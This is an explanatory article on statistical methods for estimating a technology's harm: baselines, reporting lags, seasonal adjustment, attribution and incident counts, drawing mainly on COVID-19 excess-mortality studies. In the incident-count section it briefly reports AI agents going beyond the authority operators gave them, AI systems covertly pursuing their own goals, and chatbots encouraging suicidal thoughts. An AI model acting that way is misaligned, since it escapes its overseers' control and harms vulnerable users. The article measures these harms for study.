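# Estimating the harm done by a new technology: baselines, reporting lags, seasonal adjustment, attribution and incident counts

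## What a harm estimate compares, and which method to use

Estimating the harm done by a new technology means quantifying the deaths, injuries, losses or other damage that would not have happened without it. Drug regulators do this for medicines and vaccines, road-safety researchers do it for vehicles, and in the last few years a small group of researchers has tried to do it for artificial intelligence. The records differ a lot between fields, but analysts face mostly the same decisions. They have to choose what to compare the observed harm with, how to account for reports that have not arrived yet, how to treat an outcome that rises every winter anyway, and which cases to attribute to the technology. Two careful analysts who choose differently can get very different estimates from the same records.

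### The comparison nobody can observe

Suppose a hospital starts using software to read its chest scans, and over the next year twelve patients die after the software misses a tumour. Twelve is not the harm. The radiologists who used to read the scans missed tumours too. The harm is twelve minus the number of such deaths the hospital would have had without the software, and nobody can look that number up, because the hospital did switch. (If the radiologists would have missed fifteen, the harm is negative.)

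Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 3*, describes a causal effect as a contrast between the world as it is, which is in principle observable, and the world as it might have been, which is not. A patient has two potential outcomes, one with the treatment and one without, and the effect is the difference between them. Only one of the two happens, which statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. They call the outcome that did not happen the counterfactual.

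The average effect of a treatment is easier to estimate than its effect in a single case. If a researcher treats a randomly chosen half of a large group, the two halves will be alike on average in everything else, so the untreated half shows what would have happened without the treatment. But new technologies are rarely assigned at random. Either the people who want them adopt them first, and those people differ from everyone else, or nearly everybody gets them at once and no untreated group remains. Epidemics can present the same problem. COVID-19 reached all of Italy in 2020, though unevenly, so, as *Local mortality estimates during the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* points out, there were no unaffected towns to compare with the affected ones. The study instead used deaths in 2015–2019 to estimate what 2020 would have been like without the pandemic.

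A baseline is an estimate of the counterfactual, the amount of harm expected in the same period if the technology had not been in use. The excess is the observed harm minus the baseline. *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example in which 100 deaths were expected and 140 occurred, so the excess is 40.

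They also note that the excess stays uncertain even where a country has registered every death, because the expected number is itself an estimate. In their example, there were 140 observed deaths. If the true baseline could be anywhere from 90 to 110, the excess could be anywhere from 30 to 50, so a 10% error in the baseline becomes a 25% error in the excess. With 105 observed deaths, the same baseline range would leave it unclear whether there was any harm.

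### Three factors behind every count

The observed side of the comparison has its own trouble, which is that many harms never reach any record. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, warn that a raw count of AI incidents mixes together how widely people use the systems, how often use leads to harm, and how readily anyone notices and reports it. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, name the same three factors. They multiply:

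**expected recorded harms = exposure × harm rate × recording probability**

Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm, measured in a unit that suits the case, such as miles driven, users or conversations. The harm rate is the number of harms per unit of exposure. The recording probability is the chance that a harm has entered the data by the day of the count. "Expected" means the average, because the actual count varies by chance. A process that averages 20 records a year will produce 15 in some years and 25 in others.

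Suppose people hold 1,000,000 conversations with a chatbot in its first year. One conversation in 10,000 harms somebody, and a public database records 20% of the harms, so there are 100 harms and 20 records. In the second year, the number of conversations doubles and the rate of harm per conversation stays the same, so there are 200 harms. But journalists have become interested in the subject, and the database now records 30% of harms, so it gains 60 records.

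So the record has tripled, the harm has doubled, and the danger of a single conversation has not changed. Someone who sees only the 20 and the 60 cannot tell this story from several quite different ones:

| Exposure | Harm rate | Recording probability | Records | Actual harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 2 | unchanged | × 1.5 | × 3 | × 2 |
| × 3 | unchanged | unchanged | × 3 | × 3 |
| unchanged | × 3 | unchanged | × 3 | × 3 |
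| × 2 | halved | × 3 | × 3 | unchanged |

To find the change in the harm rate, an analyst has to divide the change in the record by the changes in the other two factors: 3 ÷ (2 × 1.5) = 1. That takes outside information on both factors, not just the number of conversations.

Mengesha and colleagues work through a similar real case. They estimate that US users had about 4 million conversations with chatbots in 2024 in which they sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and about 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The harm rate fell from 60% to 33%, but the number of harmful conversations grew by two thirds. These figures are rough because they extend numbers that OpenAI published about ChatGPT to every other chatbot. Over the same two years, the number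 of individual cases the researchers found in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news stories, rose from two to six. If those counts were reliable, a tripling of recorded cases against a 1.7-fold rise in harm would imply that the recording probability rose about 1.8-fold. Two and six are far too few to support that conclusion, and the database mostly catches conversations that ended in physical harm. But someone with only those two counts would have concluded that chatbots were getting more dangerous, even though the estimated harm rate fell.

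The recording probability is usually the hardest of the three factors to find out, partly because it is the product of several other probabilities. *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* (Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of an infection that causes symptoms in 90% of the people who catch it. Of those with symptoms, 60% see a doctor, and the health system reports 55% of the cases that doctors see. The recording probability is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.55, or about 30%, so each reported case stands for roughly 3.4 infections. Recording an AI harm involves similar steps. The victim has to notice the harm, suspect the software and tell someone, and then a reporter or database editor has to think it worth writing up.

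The recording probability also changes over time. Gibbons and colleagues expect doctors and patients to detect a larger share of cases in outbreak years, when awareness is high and press coverage is heavy. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 paper on insuring AI systems, warns of the same effect in the AI Incident Database: public attention to AI brings in more reports just as use is growing, which produces a correlation between use and incidents that is not caused by the systems' behaviour. The paper also describes an opposite effect, in which failures are reported less once they become too routine to be news, and suggests that this effect is probably far larger. If so, a flat count could hide a rising number of harms.

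The identity also requires that each record describe a real harm that the technology caused, and that each harm be recorded only once. Duplicates, false alarms and harms that would have happened anyway all inflate the count. Attribution is the problem of deciding which harms would have happened without the technology.

### When the harm happened and when the report arrived

Every recorded harm has an event date, the day it happened, and a report date, the day it entered the data. The time between them is the reporting lag. A chart of harms over time can use either date, and the choice can change whether harms appear to be rising or falling.

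In England in 2020, deaths among people with laboratory-confirmed COVID-19 peaked on 9 April, but reports of those deaths peaked on 22 April (Seaman, Samartsidis and colleagues, 2022, *Nowcasting COVID‐19 deaths in England by age and region*). The daily reports therefore showed a worsening epidemic for almost two weeks after deaths had begun to fall. Sweden's Public Health Agency published its figures by date of death, while widely used international trackers showed the deaths newly confirmed each day (*Nowcasting COVID-19 Statistics Reported with Delay*), so their charts differed without either being wrong.

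Counting harms by event date puts each one in the period when it happened, but the latest figures are too low because some reports haven't arrived yet, so the line seems to turn down. Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2026) call this right truncation in *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*. In the identity, the recording probability is lower for recent events because less time has passed. If 100 harms happen every month and 30 of them eventually reach the database, but only half of those 30 arrive promptly, the latest month will show 15, and a steady harm will appear to have halved. Counting by report date avoids this false drop, but it spreads events over later weeks and creates a spike when a clerk clears a backlog.

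According to Abraham and colleagues, databases usually list AI incidents by report date, which is days to months after the event. They found that the lag varies by type of incident, with a mean of 170 days for incidents involving self-driving cars and a median of one day for recent ones involving deepfakes, which are convincing fake images, audio or video of real people. A jump in one month's self-driving car entries may therefore include many incidents that happened half a year earlier.

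### Choosing among three methods

With this in hand, the first decision is which method to use, and it depends mostly on what somebody was already counting.

**(a) Measuring the excess over a baseline** works when the outcome was on record before the technology arrived and has been counted the same way since. Deaths are the standard example, because many countries register all of them whatever the cause. Msemburi and colleagues estimate 14.83 million excess deaths worldwide in 2020 and 2021, against 5.42 million that countries reported as due to COVID-19. The method's main advantage is that the analyst does not have to judge the cause of any single death, but for the same reason it cannot separate causes. Their figure includes people who died because the pandemic disrupted health services, and an excess measured after a technology's arrival would likewise include the effects of everything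 else that changed in those years.

It also can't detect a small harm inside a large total. If a country has about 10,000 deaths a month, chance alone will make the monthly count vary by about 100 (the square root of the count, if deaths occur independently), so 30 extra deaths a month from a technology would not be noticeable.

**(b) The analyst can compare harm rates with an older technology.** This requires exposure figures for both technologies, and harm must be recorded in much the same way for each so that the recording probabilities cancel. The method suits driverless cars. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Kusano and colleagues, which compared 7.1 million miles of driverless travel by the company Waymo with human benchmarks and found an 80% lower rate of crashes with a reported injury. Such comparisons cover only the operators that publish their mileage.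 They also don't measure total harm. If a new vehicle causes half as many injuries per mile but people travel three times as many miles, injuries go up by half.

**(c) Count incidents.** This is the remaining method when there is no earlier record and no measure of exposure. For example, AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser) sometimes act outside the authority their operators gave them. Scientific American describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents went beyond their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended. No statistical office counted such events ten years ago, and there is no public total of the tasks that agents attempt.

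The baseline for incidents in which an AI agent exceeds its authority is zero, because they cannot happen without AI agents. Every genuine incident is therefore excess, and the difficulty is in measuring how much people use agents and how fully incidents are recorded. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an entry in its public monitor of AI incidents, gives more than 300 reported incidents for July 2026, nearly double the number for June. The increase alone does not show that agents became more prone to misbehave, because people may have used them more or looked harder for incidents.

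An incident count can establish that a kind of harm occurs. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collects public evidence of AI systems covertly pursuing their own goals for this reason, since behaviour that appears in a laboratory test may never occur in ordinary use. A count also sets a minimum, because the true number of harms cannot be lower than the number of genuine ones on record. It does not show how much higher the true number is, and sometimes that cannot be determined. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the highest plausible value is more than a hundred times the lowest, and they treat the decision not to estimate as a finding.

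## Choosing the baseline

Suppose an outcome was on record for five years before a technology arrived. The yearly counts were 100, 104, 108, 112 and 116, and in the technology's first year the count is 130. To get the excess, an analyst has to say what the sixth count would have been without the technology, and the same five numbers support several answers:

| Baseline | Expected count | Excess |
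|---|---|---|
| Average of the five years | 108 | 22 |
| Average of the last three years | 112 | 18 |
| Last year alone | 116 | 14 |
| Straight line through the five years | 120 | 10 |

All the estimates are arithmetically correct, yet the largest is more than double the smallest. The straight line looks right in this example because the counts rose by exactly 4 every year. Real counts fluctuate, which makes it much less obvious which estimate to prefer.

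### Which years to use, and whether they form a trend

The reference period should end before the technology could have done any harm, because harm during that period raises the baseline and hides some of the later harm. This is easy to arrange for a vaccine with a launch date but harder for something people take up gradually. Suppose a few people already used the technology in the last two reference years of the example, and it caused 2 of the 112 cases in the first and 4 of the 116 in the second. Without those cases, the line would predict about 116 instead of 120, and the excess would be 14 instead of 10.

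A baseline taken from the latest year is closest to the period of interest, but that year may have been unusual. An average of several years smooths out unusual ones but lags behind any trend. If cases are rising by 4 a year, a five-year average gives a baseline that is 12 too low, because it describes the middle of the five years, which is three years before the year in question. The gap widens by another 4 for each further year the analyst keeps the same average. If cases are falling, the baseline is too high and can hide real harm. Ferenci (2023), in *Comparing methods to predict baseline mortality for excess mortality calculations*, notes that mortality almost always has a long-term trend, so an average of past deaths will usually have this problem.

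Extending a trend removes the lag but makes the baseline more sensitive to noise. If single years scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 10, a five-year average has a standard error of about 4.5. A line fitted to the same five years has a standard error of about 10.5 one year ahead and 13.4 two years ahead. A line fitted to only three years has a standard error of about 15 one year ahead and 43 five years ahead.

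The choice of baseline determines whether Sweden's excess mortality during the pandemic comes out positive or negative. In *Excess mortality or excessive assumptions?*, Kucharski examines a claim by directors of the US National Institutes of Health that Sweden had the lowest age-adjusted excess mortality in the world between March 2020 and December 2024. The graph behind the claim used average mortality in 2017–19 as its baseline. But Swedish mortality fell in both 2018 and 2019, so this average was well above the 2019 level. Against that baseline, Sweden's excess is negative, which implies that more Swedes would have died without the pandemic. When Kucharski instead fitted a straight line to the same three years, the excess was clearly positive.

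He could get almost any ranking of Sweden, the United States and New Zealand by changing the reference period. A trend line fitted to 2018 and 2019 alone makes Sweden look worse than the United States. One fitted to 2013–15, a choice he calls arbitrary and unjustified, gives New Zealand the highest excess and the United States the lowest.

The line through 2017–19 isn't a good baseline either. Because it is fitted to only three points, a final year that happens to be 1% too low lowers the forecast five years ahead by more than 3%. Kucharski prefers a flexible model fitted to 2010–19, which suggests a nearly straight decline and makes a negative excess hard to believe. But the unusually low 2019 figure leaves the steepness of the decline uncertain, and he thinks it is nearly impossible to compare Sweden reliably with other countries over the whole period. Every baseline he tried shows that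 Sweden was hit hard in 2020.

*Excess mortality due to Covid-19?* compares two baselines for 2020, the average death rates of 2016–19 and rates extrapolated from the trend over those years. It reports the standardised mortality ratio, which is observed deaths divided by expected deaths after allowing for age. Germany's ratio was 0.976 with the average, a small deficit, and 1.009 with the trend, a small excess. Sweden's rose from 1.030 to 1.083, while Spain's was about 1.15 with both. The choice of baseline may therefore determine whether an estimate shows a harm of 1 or 2%, but it is unlikely to hide one as large as Spain's.

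### The shape of the trend, and what went wrong for Germany

The exact shape of the trend often matters little for a forecast one year ahead. A constant percentage rise fits the example counts about as well as a straight line, and it gives a forecast of 120.5 instead of 120. Ten years ahead, the forecasts are 168 for the percentage rise and 156 for the straight line, so the choice matters to an analyst who plans to track a technology for a decade.

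Some analysts fit a spline, a flexible curve made of short pieces that join smoothly, instead of choosing the baseline's shape in advance. This works well within the range of the data, where points on both sides constrain the curve. Beyond the last point there are no data to constrain it, and the usual kind of spline continues in the direction it was heading, so the last year or two of data can strongly affect the forecast.

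In May 2022, the World Health Organization published estimates of excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 for every country. *Estimating Global and Country-Specific Excess Mortality During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Knutson, Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. For a country with monthly records, it models the logarithm of expected deaths as a spline for the yearly trend plus a repeating seasonal curve, both usually fitted to 2015–19. The trend therefore rests on five yearly levels. The estimate for Germany was 195,000 excess deaths (95% interval 161,000 to 229,000), which Ferenci notes was larger than every earlier estimate. The estimate from the World Mortality Dataset, a public collection of national death counts, was 85,123.

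Msemburi and colleagues later explained that two things had gone wrong. The WHO scales up a country's death counts when it suspects that some deaths went unregistered, and it had done so for Germany's 2016–18 counts, although German registration is excellent. This made 2019 look like a dip, and the spline followed the dip downwards, so extending it into 2020 and 2021 gave too few expected deaths. Part of the dip was also real. According to the Science Media Center's *Global excess mortality due to COVID-19* (2022), Germany had unusually many deaths in 2018, because of a strong influenza wave, and rather few in 2019.

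The same effect appears in the worked example if the fifth count is changed from 116 to 106. A straight line fitted to the five counts then predicts 112 and 114 for the next two years. A curve flexible enough to pass through every point might be falling by 6 a year at the last one, and would then predict 100 and 94. If 130 cases occur in each of the two years, the total excess is 34 with the line and 66 with the curve.

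Jon Wakefield, who led the modelling, told reporters that his team noticed a problem almost straight away, according to a University of Washington page. The team went back to the unscaled German counts and replaced the spline with a linear trend. The corrected estimate was 122,000 (101,000 to 143,000), 37% lower than before. Sweden's excess deaths had been underestimated because an unnecessary correction to its 2019 count made expected deaths too high. The same repair raised the Swedish estimate by 19%, from 11,300 (9,900 to 12,700) to 13,400 (11,700 to 15,200).

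It isn't settled how much of the German error came from the spline. Msemburi and colleagues report that on the unscaled counts a spline and a straight line gave similar results for both countries, which would make the scaling the main cause. But when Ferenci fitted both to unscaled German data, the spline still turned downwards while the straight line rose. His reconstruction used weekly counts and a continuous time variable, whereas the WHO used monthly counts and whole years, and that may explain the disagreement. He also had to guess how flexible the WHO had made its curve.

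Estimates for Germany still conflicted after the correction. In comments collected by the Science Media Center, the statistician Christoph Rothe called the new calculation ad hoc and said 122,000 was still well above more reliable estimates, which were about 70,000 from the Federal Statistical Office and about 35,000 from work by De Nicola, Kauermann and Höhle. *Reports of deaths are an exaggeration* found 101,505 in a later WHO dataset, a figure that appeared in none of the WHO-endorsed publications it had checked. Germany had officially counted 115,537 COVID-19 deaths over the period. The first WHO estimate therefore implied that the official count had missed many deaths, while the corrected estimate was close to that count and the lowest estimates were far below it. Nobody disputes that German deaths are well recorded. Germany has more than 900,000 deaths a year, so the difference of 73,000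 between the WHO's first and second estimates is only about 4% of the deaths expected over two years.

### Testing methods on deaths with a known answer

Ferenci tested which method comes closest to the true baseline by using simulated data, for which he knew that baseline. He generated weekly deaths for 2000–2023 from a long-term trend, a yearly wave, and random peaks for influenza and heat, all tuned to resemble Germany. He fitted each method to the data up to 2019, used it to predict deaths in 2020–2023, and compared the prediction with the simulated deaths. He did this 1,000 times for each setting.

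The four methods were an average, a straight line, the WHO's spline, and a different spline method by Acosta and Irizarry, which falls back on a straight line when there are few years of data. All four also allowed for season. He tried them on four kinds of long-term trend, and the table gives the mean squared error of each method at its best setting:

| True trend | Average | Straight line | WHO spline | Acosta–Irizarry |
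|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curved, like Germany's | 930 | 366 | 553 | 388 |
| Straight | 961 | 70 | 89 | 73 |
| Constant | 969 | 1,150 | 1,418 | 1,182 |
| Rising, then falling | 8,014 | 10,703 | 8,067 | 8,380 |

The errors are comparable along a row but not down a column, because the simulated countries have different numbers of deaths. For the Germany-like trend, the average's squared error is about two and a half times the straight line's, so its typical error is about 1.6 times as large. Ferenci concludes that the average was the worst method in almost all cases, although it has the lowest error in two of the four rows. In one of these, where mortality rises and then falls, its lead over the WHO spline is tiny compared with the variation between simulations. The other is constant mortality, which he considers very unlikely in practice.

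These are also best-case results, because Ferenci knew the truth and could pick the best setting for each method. Poor settings did far worse. The main setting for the WHO spline is a number that limits how much the curve can bend. He found that 3 worked best for Germany-like data and that nothing above 5 was acceptable. The software's default is 10, which he suspects the WHO used. With that default and a reference period starting in 2015, he got a meaningless forecast for the real Germany, which he thinks a quick look at a plot would probably have exposed. The Acosta–Irizarry method also failed when he let its curve bend too often, but it depended much less on the starting year. The straight line had no such setting, but it needed a starting year after which the trend was roughly straight.

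When there is a visible trend, a stiff curve or a straight line is probably a safer default than an average, and a flexible curve fitted to five years of data seems risky. The simulations don't cover other shapes of trend, and Ferenci left out the population's size and age.

### Years that were not normal

Most reference periods contain at least one unusual year. European countries had a severe influenza epidemic in 2015, and Nepomuceno, Klimkin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sensitivity of excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* that including that year raises the baseline. This is true when the baseline is an average. When it is a straight line projected forward, a bad year at the start of the reference period lowers it, because the trend looks flatter or more steeply downward than it was. If the first count in the example had been 110 instead of 100, the five-year average would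 rise from 108 to 110, but the line's prediction would fall from 120 to 116. A bad year at the end raises both, but it raises the line's prediction four times as much as the average.

Influenza epidemics are common. In Ferenci's simulation, which he modelled on Germany, 45% of winters have one. If an analyst deletes every bad winter, the baseline describes a world without influenza, and the next ordinary epidemic will count as excess. Leaving a year out is easier to defend when its cause could not have recurred, such as an earthquake or a change in the recording rules. Germany's statistical office uses the median of the four preceding years, which limits the influence of any single year without anyone having to decide whether to exclude it.

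Analysts must also decide whether to remove deaths from other events from the observed count. Knutson and colleagues kept deaths from heatwaves and wars in their pandemic counts, while other groups removed some of them. An analyst who removes heatwave deaths from the year under study should also leave them out of the baseline, or the estimated excess will be too small.

### A population that grows and ages

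Deaths also rise when a population grows or ages. A town might have 8,000 people under 65, of whom 2 in 1,000 die each year, and 2,000 older people, of whom 40 in 1,000 die. Its expected deaths are 16 + 80 = 96 a year. Some years later the town still has 10,000 people, but 2,300 of them are now over 65. Expected deaths rise to about 107 a year, although the risk at each age hasn't changed. If better medicine has meanwhile cut every risk by 10%, expected deaths are about 97, so the two changes nearly cancel out.

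A trend in total deaths can capture both changes as long as they continue at the same pace. A more careful approach is to estimate a death rate for each age group and apply it to the current population of that group. To compare countries, researchers often use an age-standardised rate, which is the rate a country would have if its population had the age mix of a fixed standard population. The crude rate is deaths divided by population. In France and the United States, the crude rate rose during the 2010s while the standardised rate fell, so an average of past years gives a baseline that is too low for the crude rate and too high for the standardised rate.

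Nepomuceno and colleagues measured how much this choice and others matter, using deaths in 26 countries and regions in 2020. They built 16 scenarios from crude and standardised death rates, three reference periods (2010–19, 2015–19 and 2017–19), weekly and monthly data, and four methods. One method averaged the death rate for each week of the year over the reference period. The other three included a linear trend and differed mainly in how they handled seasonality.

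The choices of rate and method mattered most, although the three methods with a trend agreed closely with one another. With standardised rates, the average gave the lowest excess in every country, because those rates had been falling. The gap between the average and the trend methods ranged from 26 deaths per 100,000 people in New Zealand to about 130 in Lithuania, where the trend methods gave nearly four times as much excess as the average did. With crude rates, the average gave the highest excess in 17 countries and the lowest in nine. Switching between crude and standardised rates changed the estimate for Italy, which has one of the world's oldest populations, by 45 to 105 deaths per 100,000.

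Changing the reference period moved the estimates by 0.1 to 55 deaths per 100,000, while switching between weekly and monthly data moved them by less than about 3.5. So the first things to check in someone else's estimate are whether the baseline includes a trend and whether it adjusts for age. Whether the data are weekly or monthly matters little, at least for a whole-year total.

Country rankings by excess were mostly similar across the scenarios, with rank correlations generally above 0.9. Even with correlations that high, a few of the 26 countries could change rank substantially. With standardised rates, Lithuania went from 11th place to first when the researchers added a trend to the average. Italy rose to first when they used crude rates with a trend.

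The right estimate depends on what it will be used for. A crude rate includes the extra deaths a country suffers because its people are old. Someone planning hospital beds wants those deaths included, but someone comparing how well two governments protected their citizens probably doesn't.

### What the interval leaves out

Analysts usually put one of two easily confused intervals around the baseline. A confidence interval (or, in Bayesian work, a credible interval) covers the average count that the model expects. A prediction interval covers the single count that would have occurred, and it is wider because it includes the chance variation of one year. Knutson and colleagues warn that the intervals around their expected deaths are the narrower kind, and that readers should not expect 95% of the observed counts to fall inside them.

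Go back to the straight line that predicts 120. Even if the line is exactly right, a count of independent events with that average has a standard deviation of about 11, so 95% of years would fall roughly between 99 and 141. A count of 130 is then unremarkable, and the excess of 10 could be luck. If the same figures are in thousands, chance moves the count by only a few hundred, and an excess of 10,000 is far outside the interval. (Real death counts vary more than this, because one epidemic causes many deaths at once.)

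But whether the figures are single cases or thousands, the interval is calculated as if the straight line were the right model. The five-year average has its own interval around 108, and neither interval allows for the possibility that the other model is correct. With large counts, this omitted uncertainty can easily be greater than the uncertainty the interval includes. The WHO's original interval for Germany began at 161,000 and the corrected one ends at 143,000, so the two don't overlap. Jonas Schöley, a demographer who had criticised the first German figure, told the Science Media Center that some modelling uncertainty always remains beyond the statistical uncertainty, including in the corrected WHO model. He advised readers to rely on patterns that all plausible models share and to ignore small differences between countries.

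Averaging several models helps less than one might hope. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, which made its own global estimates, combined six models of expected deaths. According to Knutson and colleagues, it drew 100 versions of each model's prediction and took a weighted combination of them. Disagreement among the six models then mostly averages out instead of widening the interval. A simpler solution is to publish the excess under every baseline the analyst considers defensible, as in the table at the start of this section. The resulting range is not a 95% interval, and it depends on which baselines are included, but readers can see both limitations.

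### Checking a baseline before relying on it

An analyst can back-test a method by trying it on years before the technology arrived, when the true excess was zero. In the example, the analyst can predict the fifth count from the first four. The average gives 106, the previous year 112 and the line 116. The true count was 116, so they miss by 10, 4 and 0. Predicting the fourth count from the first three gives misses of 8, 4 and 0. An average that is too low every time is biased, and there is no reason to expect the bias to vanish in the year the technology arrives.

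The test should match the real task, so if the estimate covers two years, the analyst should hide two years at a time and add up the errors over both. The collected errors also give a more realistic idea of the uncertainty than the model's own interval, because they include the error that comes from using a wrong model. If a method has missed by 5% in either direction in quiet years, an excess of 3% is no evidence of harm. Doing this properly takes a long record, and a five-year reference period leaves hardly any years to hide. Ferenci recommends this kind of testing as an objective alternative to judging plots by eye. Unlike his simulations, it uses real fluctuations, but it can only test the kinds of change that occurred in the record.

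Back-testing also can't detect a change that coincides with the technology's arrival, such as a new reporting rule or a recession. To check for one, the analyst can run the same calculation on an outcome the technology cannot affect, which epidemiologists call a negative-control outcome. For software that reads chest scans, this might be deaths from skin cancer at the same hospital. If the hospital began to take in sicker patients that year, both these deaths and the harm being studied should rise.

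Suppose the control outcome had an expected count of 60 and an observed count of 65. Both outcomes would then be 8.3% above their baselines, since the main outcome had 130 observed cases against 120 expected. A shared cause, rather than the technology, may explain the excess of 10. If the observed control count were 60, a shared cause would be less likely, though with counts this small, chance alone could produce either result.

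It is hard to find a control that the technology doesn't affect, even indirectly, but that responds to everything else in the same way as the outcome being measured. Road deaths, for example, may be a poor control for a virus. An infection doesn't cause collisions, but Knutson and colleagues list traffic accidents among the causes of death that may have fallen where lockdowns kept people at home. The analyst should choose the control, like the reference period and the trend, before seeing the resulting estimate.

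## Adjusting for season and calendar

More people die in winter than in summer. In Ferenci's simulated German data, seasonal variation alone put deaths about 7% above the trend in early February and 7% below it in early August. If a technology went on sale in August and harmed nobody, weekly deaths would still be about 15% higher by February, and an analyst who compared the two months might blame the technology. The rise in the OECD's count of loss-of-control incidents from June to July 2026 also comes from comparing two different months of the year.

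The simplest way to adjust for season is to compare each month with the same month a year earlier, which Rosenberg, in an older US paper on vital statistics, called perhaps the most familiar method. But a single past winter is an unreliable baseline for the next. *Excess winter mortality in Finland, 1971–2019* found that the winter death rate among people aged 60 and over exceeded the rate for the rest of the year by between 4% (men in 2013) and 31% (women in 1975). Part of that range reflects a long decline, but the excess also varied a lot from year to year. A regression can average over several winters.

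### The standard regression

For monthly counts, the usual model is:

**log(expected count) = a + b·t + c·sin(2πt/12) + d·cos(2πt/12) + log(exposure)**

Here t is the number of months since the start of the data. The left side is a logarithm, so each term multiplies the count, and winter raises it by a percentage rather than by a fixed number of cases.

The level, a, sets the overall height of the curve, and b is the trend. If b is 0.01, the expected count grows by about 1% a month, or 13% a year.

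This method, called harmonic regression, uses a sine and a cosine that each repeat every 12 months. A sine alone would fix the date of the peak in advance, but adding a cosine lets the data determine it. Together they make a single wave with a height of √(c² + d²). If c is 0.06 and d is 0.08, the height is 0.10, so the count is about 10.5% above the trend at the peak and 9.5% below it at the trough. If t is 0 in January, the peak falls in February.

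The last term, called an offset, has no coefficient to estimate, so doubling the exposure doubles the expected count. The trend and seasonal terms then describe the rate of harm per unit of exposure instead of the raw count.

A single wave rises and falls symmetrically, but few seasonal patterns do. Ferenci describes two common alternatives. One adds a second sine and cosine that repeat every six months, which allows a sharper peak. The other uses a spline whose end in December joins its beginning in January. Neither suits an outcome that follows school terms, because terms start and end abruptly. A separate level for each month, or one for term time and one for holidays, would probably fit better.

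### From influenza deaths to outbreak alarms

This kind of model goes back to Robert Serfling's *Methods for current statistical analysis of excess pneumonia-influenza deaths* (1963). Serfling wanted a standard curve of the deaths to expect in each season because death certificates were a poor guide to influenza deaths. Doctors missed influenza as the cause of some deaths and wrongly recorded it as the cause of others. Analysts who use his method fit the curve to months when little influenza is circulating, extend it through the winter, and attribute the deaths above it to influenza.

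Gagnon, Acosta and colleagues (2018), in *Pandemic Paradox*, applied Serfling models to monthly deaths in the United States and Mexico. Their estimates for the 2009 influenza pandemic were lower than the plain count of pneumonia and influenza deaths because the model excludes pneumonia deaths that influenza didn't cause. The model also made a peak clearer among 52-year-olds, who were born in 1957, during an earlier pandemic.

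The method's weakness is that it must extrapolate the winter height of the wave from summer data, which show only the bottom. *Determinants of Influenza Mortality Trends* notes that the height depends on which months the analyst counts as summer, and that the model can produce a negative number of influenza deaths. The model can also attribute deaths to influenza when their real cause follows the same seasonal pattern.

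Public-health agencies adapted this approach to raise an alarm within days of an unusual count. The UK Health Security Agency and its predecessors have used the Farrington algorithm since the early 1990s. The original version has no seasonal term. *Bovine mortality*, which applies the algorithm to cattle deaths, explains that it predicts the count for this March, for example, from counts in earlier Marches. This leaves few data points for each prediction. According to *Outbreak detection algorithms based on generalized linear model*, Noufaily and colleagues addressed this in 2013 with a flexible version that uses more of the recent data and adds a seasonal term.

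*Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* (Simms, Charlett and colleagues, 2025) describes how the agency runs the algorithm. The model uses five years of weekly counts, with a trend and a separate level for each of ten parts of the year. It gives less weight to past weeks with unusually high counts, so that an old outbreak doesn't hide a new one. It then calculates a threshold that the count should exceed by chance in only 0.5% of weeks. If the expected count is 40 and the threshold is 60, a count of 64 scores (64 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40) = 1.2, and any score of 1 or more triggers an alarm.

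### Whether ordinary winters belong in the baseline

A baseline built from the same weeks of past years includes their influenza deaths, so an ordinary winter shows no excess. Shkolnikov, Klimkin and colleagues (2022), in *What should be the baseline when calculating excess mortality*, object that this treats winter deaths as inevitable when some could be prevented. Using weekly age-standardised death rates for 35 industrialised countries from 2000 to 2020, they calculated the excess from two baselines without winter peaks. One uses the lowest weekly rates of previous years, and the other is the average of the 13 lowest weekly rates in the same year.

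Both alternative methods gave a higher excess than conventional methods. In years without an extraordinary epidemic, the conventional estimates were typically negative or close to zero, while the alternative estimates were substantial. By the alternative estimates, total losses over two or three such years were comparable with those from COVID-19.

EuroMOMO, a network that monitors deaths across Europe every week, also keeps winter epidemics out of its baseline, but does so to detect rises quickly. Its *Methods* explains that it fits the expected number of deaths only to data from weeks 16–25 and 37–44, with a yearly sine curve where needed. Its *Frequently asked questions about mortality monitoring* acknowledges that many winters will therefore show increased mortality. In the winter of 2023/24, 19 of the 25 participating countries and regions reported increased mortality, according to *Excess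 mortality in Europe coincides with peaks of COVID-19*.

A baseline for measuring a technology's harm should include the ordinary winter rise in deaths, which would have happened anyway. Shkolnikov and colleagues ask how many deaths better prevention might avoid, and their baselines can mislead when used for another purpose. Suppose a country has 1,000 deaths a week for 39 weeks and 1,200 a week for the 13 weeks of winter. Measured from the 13 lowest weeks, its excess is 2,600 deaths a year before any technology arrives. If a technology then causes 20 deaths a week all year, the lowest weeks rise to 1,020 and the excess is still 2,600. Measured from a conventional baseline, which includes the ordinary winter, the excess correctly rises from zero to 1,040.

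The lowest weeks are also low partly by chance. In a country that averages 1,000 deaths a week with no seasonal pattern, the 13 lowest weeks of the year would average about 960 by chance alone. Using them as the baseline would produce an apparent excess of roughly 2,000 deaths a year. This bias is proportionally smaller in bigger countries.

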